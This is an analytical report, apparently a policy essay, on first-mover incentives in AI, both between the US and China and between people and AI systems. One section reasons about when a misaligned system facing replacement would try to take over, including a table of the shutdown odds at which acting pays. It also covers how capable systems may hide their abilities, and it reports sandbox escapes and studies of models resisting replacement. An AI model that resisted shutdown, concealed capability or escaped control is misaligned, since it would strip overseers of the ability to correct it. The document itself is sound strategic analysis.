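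Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Under assumptions that make catastrophe bad enough, it is the best outcome for both. But each state controls only its own restraint and has to guess what the other will do. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), similarly compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The benefit of cooperation they have in mind is partly the modest one of preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

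The size of the loser's share is also a practical obstacle to a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, a freeze that preserves the American lead would fail for the same reason that promising the loser a fifth of the prize fails in Tan's model.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. The pause applied to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and lasted two weeks, according to Axios.

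On 20 September another model under training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says the pause covered only internal development, so customers could keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it would not restart the training run in which the model gained this access.

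Both pauses concerned training, whereas Tan's model is about the decision to deploy. A closer parallel came on 28 September, when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

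OpenAI's rivals varied in how much they slowed down. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. These steps followed three sandbox escapes by its own models, so they are weak evidence that it was matching OpenAI. Zhipu AI held back GLM-5.3's files for only two weeks. Google and xAI backed the call for a slowdown, which is a much smaller commitment than stopping a training run.

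*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, though agreement might be hard to reach. Demand for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was so high at the time that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Investors also pushed against a slowdown. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI shares fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for one, although Altman had also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares.

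OpenAI's pauses are only slight evidence against the strict view that no company will ever slow down alone. The second lasted 11 days, at a time when the best openly available models were months behind. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because its agents had entered government websites without permission, and any resulting lawsuits or new rules would have hurt it more than its competitors. In Tan's model, harm that competitors don't share equally does restrain the first mover, so the pauses are compatible with even the most pessimistic of these theories. Outsiders also can't tell whether a rival gained anything from the pauses, since companies keep their training schedules secret. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model is a harder test for the strict view, because in April OpenAI had nearly matched Anthropic's best cyber model within the month.

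## Can an AI system face a window of its own?

An AI system whose goals differ from its developer's may have only a short time to act on them before the developer retrains it or replaces it with a more capable model. People can correct such a system only while it is weak, so each side may have a reason to move first. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses "prefers" to mean only that a system reliably acts as if it had a preference.

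### Why a system might run out of time

Developers replace software that does not do what they want. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AI companies to do the same with AI systems, since a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than one with 80 per cent overlap. The law treats the system as property, so courts and police would back the owner. The company gets most of the benefit from replacing the system, but everyone shares the risk that the system will resist.

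A weak system also expects its successors to outclass it. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model in 2028 that hides its aims and would like to seize power but knows it would almost certainly fail. Redwood calls such a system "early" if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1 per cent. Once its developer replaces it, its goals will matter only if a successor gains control and chooses to serve them.

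Either side could therefore act preemptively or preventively. An AI system acts preemptively if it resists because it expects a shutdown tomorrow, and preventively if it acts now because next year's model will leave it powerless. People act preemptively if they switch off a system they believe is about to attack, and preventively if they halt development because they could not control later versions.

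Between states, only the declining one has a motive to act preventively. With an AI system and people, both sides can be in decline, since a particular model loses ground to its successors while people lose ground to AI as a whole, so delay can look dangerous to both.

Mohseni models the human side in two periods. After the first, people can keep the existing bargain by halting the move to more capable and independent AI. They halt if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off. This can happen even when some division of the gains would have been better for both sides, because the AI cannot commit to honoring that division once it is stronger.

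People also have to know when to halt an AI system. If they would stop any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system gains by hiding its ability, as long as highly capable systems are not too common and concealment takes little effort and is hard to detect. In Mohseni's model, even a well-meaning system hides its ability, because it also loses if people halt it. Concealment therefore would not prove bad intentions, and people could fail to notice when their own window closes.

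### Goldstein's bargaining model

The costs of war usually push states towards a settlement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks whether they would do the same for people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. The AI systems could fight without a government of their own, either as a swarm of identical systems or in a civil war inside an existing state.

Suppose the AI side would win a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and war destroys a share d of the total. The AI side then expects p(1 − d) from war, and people expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than it expects from war. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the total, each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each between 40 and 60 per cent.

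The bargain fails if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is more likely between people and AI than between states:

- Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been such a war to learn from.
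- Developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions.
- People and AI may interpret the same evidence differently, and people may assume that machines will always obey.
- Both sides have reason to bluff, and bluffs work better when strength is hard to measure.

Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone does not cause war, because both sides might be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Developers can also run copies of a system in thousands of invented situations, an advantage no state has over a rival. But Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which reduces this advantage.

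Even with perfect information, the commitment problem would remain. Goldstein expects AI to gain power from more data and computing power, from abilities that appear suddenly, and from improving itself. As in conflicts between states, sudden gains are the most dangerous, and some concessions would themselves shift power. An AI system that accepted a working off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let it improve itself.

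Goldstein's last concern is how a war would escalate. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. That confidence may be hard to reach when the AI has no cities or civilians for humans to spare and its data centres stand inside human cities. This is a good reason to expect that such a war would be brutal, but a weaker reason to expect one to start.

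In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) criticises writers on AI risk for concentrating on machines that carry out their instructions in disastrous ways and neglecting the possibility that an AI system might attack people deliberately because it sees them as a threat to its existence. Totschnig adds that attempts to keep AI under control could provoke the catastrophe they aim to prevent. Control does give a system a reason to attack, but it also makes an attack less likely to succeed, so whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which effect is larger.

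### Acting now or waiting

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares a system that stays under human control with one that takes over at once. The system gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps running, and it values a reward on the next step at 99 per cent of the same reward now. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step, staying under control is worth about 50. Taking over is worth 99 minus any losses from the attempt, so a far-sighted system takes over unless those losses are more than about 49.

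Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is unrealistic for a weak system. The next table allows for failure. It assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing and that attempting a takeover has no other downside.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Average steps before shutdown | Value of staying | Lowest odds at which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 9% |
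| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 2% |

A system that expects to run for a long time needs better than even odds before it will act, but one that expects to last only two steps will act on a very small chance.

Waiting may also improve a system's odds. Suppose a system cares only about gaining control, has a 2 per cent chance of success today and expects a 20 per cent chance in a year, when its developer will have given it more access. It waits if it expects to be replaced in eighteen months, but acts now if it expects to be replaced in six, because waiting a year would leave it no chance. If it doesn't know the date, it acts now only if it thinks it is more than 90 per cent likely to be replaced within the year.

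The patient system is more dangerous because it eventually acts with ten times the chance of success. Frequent replacement may therefore provoke more attempts, but make each less likely to succeed. If the system expects to get something worth more than 2 per cent of full control after its replacement, that is enough to stop it from acting today.

### Do current systems fit the argument?

A closing window matters only to a system that will have the same goals next month as it does today. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards a model's behaviour and leaves developers largely ignorant of its motives. They cite reports on incidents in the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. This shows persistence within a task, but a model can seek a high score today without having a plan for next year. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with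 early misaligned AIs* considers models that pursue different goals in different contexts or at different times. Such a model would struggle to carry out a long plan. The same essay describes current AI systems as somewhat human-like and broadly decent.

The evidence that systems value their own continuation is also mixed. A system could value survival only as a means to its other goals, which it can rarely achieve once switched off. Saklakov relies on a proof that the best policy avoids shutdown for most possible reward functions in a broad class of problems. But developers don't pick reward functions at random, so the proof is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is among trained models.

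Salib and Goldstein cite two studies from December 2024 in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 resisted replacement by systems with different goals. The researchers deliberately created this conflict, so the studies show that models can resist replacement, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence of such resistance, since Rendall and colleagues cite them as examples of reward-seeking, not self-preservation.

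Developers might be able to train the motive away. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes rewarding a system separately for each episode of work, so that it gains nothing by continuing to the next one, and rewarding it for supporting its successors. The paper claims that a system trained this way would have no motive to resist shutdown, either for its own sake or to finish a task. That is too confident, because a system can learn a different goal in training from the one its developers rewarded.

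A system might also regard its successor as a continuation of itself, or expect it to have the same goals. It would then lose little by being replaced. Redwood Research doubts that a misaligned system could count on this. Two such systems may have learned different goals, particularly if the developer changed the training data, and a system that cares specifically about itself gains nothing from a similar successor. These are arguments, not test results. The swarm of agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident doesn't settle the question either, since agents that work together at the same time may not care what happens to a later model. Loyalty to successors would give a system less reason to act now, but it wouldn't make the system safe, because the system would have more reason to help a stronger model act later.

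### Legal rights

Salib and Goldstein describe the current legal situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. The threat of punishment does not deter the AI system, because it already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, rather than a right not to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would benefit the system only at its owner's expense, so the system would have good reason to doubt that people would honour it once they had something better. With the proposed rights, people might trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to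 sue, but many small deals could make continued peace worth more than victory. Mutual attack would still be a stable outcome, so peace would depend on each side expecting the other to choose trade.

An AI system could also use its property to buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people, and would not grant rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying or privacy. They accept that trade would not restrain a system so powerful that it needed nothing from people. They expect that point to come late, because even an AI that was better than people at every task could gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its time on more valuable work.

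Mohseni replies that being useful to an AI system is not enough to protect people. A system that doesn't care about them will give them no more than their cooperation is worth to it. If people need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, trade can protect them only while the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. Rights also do little to solve the problem of replacement, because a system that expects to be deleted next month has little future trade to protect, unless its property can go on serving its goals afterwards.

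### Offers to systems that disclose their aims

A system that expects to be replaced will accept less in return for not seeking control. In the earlier example, a system facing certain replacement within the year has a 2 per cent chance of control. If people offer it something worth a tenth as much as control, and it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they will deliver, the offer is worth 3 per cent as much as control. That is more than the 2 per cent it could otherwise expect, so it should accept.

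Redwood Research suggests asking such a system to reveal its misalignment, stop undermining safety work and help make later models safe. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. People have an advantage over later AI systems as bargaining partners because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

The system's main difficulty is knowing whether the offer is real. It can't enforce a contract in court, it may forget the negotiation, and it may know that developers train models on invented facts. Redwood Research thinks a record of kept promises and some immediate payments would help. People have a similar problem. They can check a confession at once, but they may not know for years whether the system has kept a promise not to seize power. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals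 that both sides can complete and verify soon.

The same essay gives other reasons why a deal might fail. A company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future, and governments may object to private negotiations with a dangerous system. If AI improves very quickly, almost no time may pass between when developers can control a system without offering it anything and when nothing they can offer is enough.

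### Keeping retired models

Keeping a retired model's files is a much smaller concession. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storage costs little, and a system that cares about its own survival may have less reason to resist retirement if its developer could run it again. But stored files don't help a system that wants to change the outside world, and the promise may not reassure a system that plans beyond the company's lifetime.

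## Which measures would narrow windows in AI?

Most ways of narrowing a window in AI need a government's backing or a rival's cooperation, though a developer can promise on its own to keep a retired model's files. Nuclear agreements worked by reducing the reward for moving first, slowing the shift in power, making the shift visible, or giving leaders more time to decide. Current AI proposals work in the same four ways. By December 2026 a few companies had voluntarily adopted weak versions of some of these proposals.

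### Riding out an attack

Nuclear planners spoke of "riding out" an attack, which meant absorbing it and retaliating afterwards instead of launching on warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), applies a similar idea to AI. Frelinger and Mueller worry that governments will race without restraint if they believe the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI development takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

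In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing MAIM's threats of sabotage with resilience. He thinks MAIM gets Cold War deterrence backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, while MAIM keeps both sides permanently ready to attack first. Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Most of the effort would go into hiding, dispersing and hardening computing sites, and into preparing infrastructure and the public to cope with disruption.

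The AI equivalent of second-strike capability depends on what a state fears. A leader fears sabotage of its AI programme. It has this capability if it can resume work quickly, using copies of its models and spare chips at other sites, and can retaliate against the saboteur. A follower fears that the leader will use AI to disarm or paralyse it. Its best protection is mostly old-fashioned: submarines and mobile missiles that AI can't find, launch orders that don't depend on vulnerable networks, and a power grid that engineers can restart by hand.

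Protecting the follower may do more for peace than protecting the leader. In the earlier calculation, a follower that saw a 70 per cent chance of being dominated, and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would prevent it, would accept a 54 per cent risk of ruinous war. The risk it would accept falls to 19 per cent if the leader's resilience cuts the attack's chance of success to 10 per cent, and to 5 per cent if the follower's own defences instead cut the chance it saw of being dominated to 10 per cent.

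Making only the leader more resilient could also give the follower a new reason to attack. A submarine hidden at sea protects a country's ability to retaliate, but a hardened data centre may be training the system that will find the other side's submarines. The follower could see the hardening as preparation for taking a decisive lead, and would then have a reason to attack before the work is finished. Dispersing a model to more sites also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

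Mazarr's plan relies on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no one can dominate at any single moment. This is plausible for weapons and manufactured goods, which people have to test and produce, but less convincing for AI research. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Mazarr accepts that fears of a sudden shift could cause instability even if the shift never came.

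A government would have reason to pay for resilience even if its rival did nothing. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that copes slightly better with AI accidents could gain a decisive competitive advantage over time.

### Promises by the leader

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that it won't use its advantage against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that this is in America's own interest, since a preventive war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

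Such a promise faces an acute commitment problem. Penalties that seem large today may not deter a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. A government's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or power changes the current ones. Patell and Guest group the signals a leading country could send by when each one requires it to give something up.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
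|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on a visible gesture | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a long-term commitment | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The refund must be worth more than domination |

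A made-up example shows why a reassuring gesture can fail even when it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 5 to a leader that will keep its word, while an aggressive leader gains the same 5 plus another 10 from domination. Both would give up 4 to reassure rivals, so rivals couldn't use the gesture to distinguish between them. If the gesture required giving up 8, only the aggressive leader would make it. A penalty of 12 imposed only for attempting domination would work much better, provided that a leader that had become dominant would still lose 12 from it.

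Patell and Guest suggest combining many small measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons programmes from most members of the congressional committees that oversee it. Congress could demand a say before a first strike, but the law would have to cover AI-enabled strikes, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week.

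They also consider stronger and more unusual ways for the United States to bind itself. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Engineers might build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A third mechanism would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if it detected an American first strike. Like any early-warning system, it could raise a false alarm, which in this case could cause enormous damage for no reason.

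Making trampling impossible would reassure rivals most, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But nobody can yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that no secret model existed, and that a model that refused to help would not build a successor that agreed to. A system that passed its rules unchanged to each successor would be hard to correct if those rules turned out to be wrong.

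Full proof may not be necessary. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it, and an even chance that it would then trample its rivals. The rival would then put the overall chance of being trampled at 12.5 per cent. Signals that halved only the last estimate would lower this to about 6 per cent. In the earlier calculation, if an attack had an even chance of working, the risk of war the rival would accept would fall from about 7 to 3 per cent. But the signals can also cause alarm, because new rules for AI weapons could convince a rival that such weapons are close.

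Sharing benefits would give rivals more than a promise. Patell and Guest mention work on eradicating disease, which would benefit everyone. But medicine would not protect a country from domination, and in Tan's model a follower needs almost half the prize before the incentive to rush disappears. Sharing computing power would protect the follower better by helping it catch up, but the follower could also use that power to build weapons.

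### Seeing what a rival is building

A state may attack a programme on suspicion alone, so inspection can prevent wars as well as catch cheats. AI is difficult to inspect because its military and civilian forms look alike. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied this problem for weapons technology in general. They ask how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation, and if the technology is also deeply embedded, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

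Limits on AI would be hard to verify. The same data centre can serve office workers and train a cyberweapon, and an inspector who learned enough to tell the difference might also learn how to copy the model or sabotage the site. American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk had a much easier job because they only had to check what left the factory.

Building verification into AI chips might ease this conflict. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips with an added processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove that the chip had followed agreed rules, or stop it from breaking them, without showing inspectors everything the chip had computed. Rivals would first need a design they all trusted. If they couldn't agree on one, each side could supply its own security processor, and the chip would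 lock unless their results matched.

Inspectors would then have to watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and deal with the many powerful chips that lack the device. They would also test finished products at random. If they took apart one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged device if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. That might be enough to stop large secret training runs, but it would do much less to stop the theft of a model, which may require only one rigged device.

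Aarne and Petrie think governments could set up a basic system fairly quickly, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take "several years". The mechanism that licenses chips could also be used as a weapon, since a hidden flaw in it might let one side switch off the other's chips.

People inside the companies can provide some visibility sooner. The first proposal in Amodei's September essay was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this in the same essay, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR. The White House has advocated similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research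 is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power.

These arrangements do little for China, which would have to trust American evaluators' reports on American companies. Anyone can test a Chinese model once its files are public, but outsiders have no comparable access to models still in training. More openness could also make the race worse, because developers who learn they are slightly behind might cut corners.

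### A waiting period

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases.

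Amodei's most specific proposal was a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen it. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has its own 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model until January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

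Two analyses suggest that the delays would be short. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

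The first two columns come from Lifland, whose figures in the upper row cover waits of 60 to 90 days. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They say the delay would be this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days if other research continued, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

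Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the proposed 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down. Lifland is more sympathetic, because even a short wait lets a company practise the technique. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block a model until its safety catches up, since experts can't yet agree on how to assess the risks.

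The wait also covers only AI research, so a company or its government could use the new model for cyber operations from the first day. The measure would therefore slow the growth of a lead without reducing the reward for using it. A powerful model would sit inside one company for two or three months, where spies could try to steal it and then use it for AI research without waiting.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

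On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system that people could not understand "may also be beyond our control". The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

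OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring those steps by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

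Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss does not measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

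Kaplan's last objection describes what happened under SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers while both sides added warheads. Satellites could at least count the launchers, but a company measures loss on text that it chooses. OpenAI, for example, used its own private code. To compare companies, an evaluator would need a shared test that none of them had seen. A limit on loss might still be useful alongside limits on computing power and tests of what finished models can do, but companies could easily get round it if it were the only limit.

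### Bills and a compact

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

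Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would narrow a window the most, because a lead can grow through models that a company never releases. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If cyber abilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, models would by then complete tasks about 14 times as long.

Closer government control could also worry rivals. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. A federal evaluator inside every American laboratory might strengthen that impression, even if the evaluator were there to slow the work.

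Britain wants to start with a set of principles called the "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for it on 30 November, and his government will pursue it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact would have a wider reach than any American law. But a promise to keep humans in control will not slow AI development until governments agree on what it forbids and how to check compliance.

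### Time to find out what happened

The planned American–Chinese hotline for AI incidents is the clearest attempt to give leaders more time. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked networks in the other, the first government could warn the second before it mistook the intrusion for an act of war. The two governments would have to agree on which incidents to report, and companies would have to tell their governments about them quickly.

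In 1967 Soviet ships could roughly check what Washington reported over the Cold War hotline. A Chinese official who heard that a swarm of AI agents had acted without orders would have much less evidence to check that claim against, and a government could make the same claim to cover a deliberate attack. Shared access to the logs after an incident would help officials check it, though the logs might reveal how the model works.

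### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies want rules that they can afford and new competitors can't. The charge deserves serious consideration because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, testing and risk assessments cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and an agreement among competitors to slow down looks much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

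The charge is stronger for some rules than for others. An expensive licence favours established companies, but a common limit on capability holds back the leaders first and lets followers catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. Someone seeking protection from competition would be unlikely to ask for either. Lawmakers could reduce the risk further by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by choosing the evaluators themselves. A better reason for suspicion is that companies may offer only limits that hardly constrain them, as the United States did in SALT I. Anthropic's 14 days fits that pattern, since its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 for everyone.

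### Handing the lead to a rival

Many people also fear that a country that slows down will lose the lead to a less careful one. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will build anything that can be built.

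The risk depends on how long the delay is. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait would put off superintelligence by about four months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, that would use up more than half of the average seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured. They would probably slow down somewhat, though, because they learn from American models. The 14-day wait would reduce the lead only slightly in either case.

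Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips. He supports three measures on chip controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But chip controls work against several of the other measures. They keep China behind for longer, which gives it more reason to fear the outcome and, if Salib is right, to refuse a deal. Supporters of chip controls also want to preserve the American lead, but a smaller lead would give China less reason to attack.

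Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. This would test China's intentions while limiting what the United States gave up, provided that the United States could tell within a few months whether China had really slowed down. American officials can't yet do so reliably, which is a strong reason to develop inspection methods before anyone agrees to use them. The United States can pause briefly on its own, but a slowdown of several years would need China to take part.

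| Measure | Main channel | Status in December 2026 | Nearest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout and Mazarr's resilience plan | Lower reward for moving first | Proposals from RAND researchers | Missile submarines and dispersed bombers |
| Signals of restraint | Lower reward for moving first | Proposal | Eisenhower's rejection of preventive war in 1954 |
| Chips that prove what they have done | More visible shift | In research, perhaps years away | Factory-gate inspection under the INF Treaty |
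| Evaluators inside companies | More visible shift | METR at Anthropic; proposed for other companies | Resident inspectors at Votkinsk |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Slower shift | 14 days at Anthropic; 60–90 days proposed | The multi-warhead test ban that Nixon would not offer |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Slower and more visible shift | Proposed by OpenAI; disputed by Anthropic | SALT I's freeze on launchers |
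| Bills in the US Congress | Slower and more visible shift | None is law | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the American bomb programme under civilian control |
| American–Chinese incident hotline | More time to decide | First steps announced in September | The 1963 hotline |
| Manchester Compact | More visible shift | British proposal for the G20 in 2027 | Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody could win a nuclear war |
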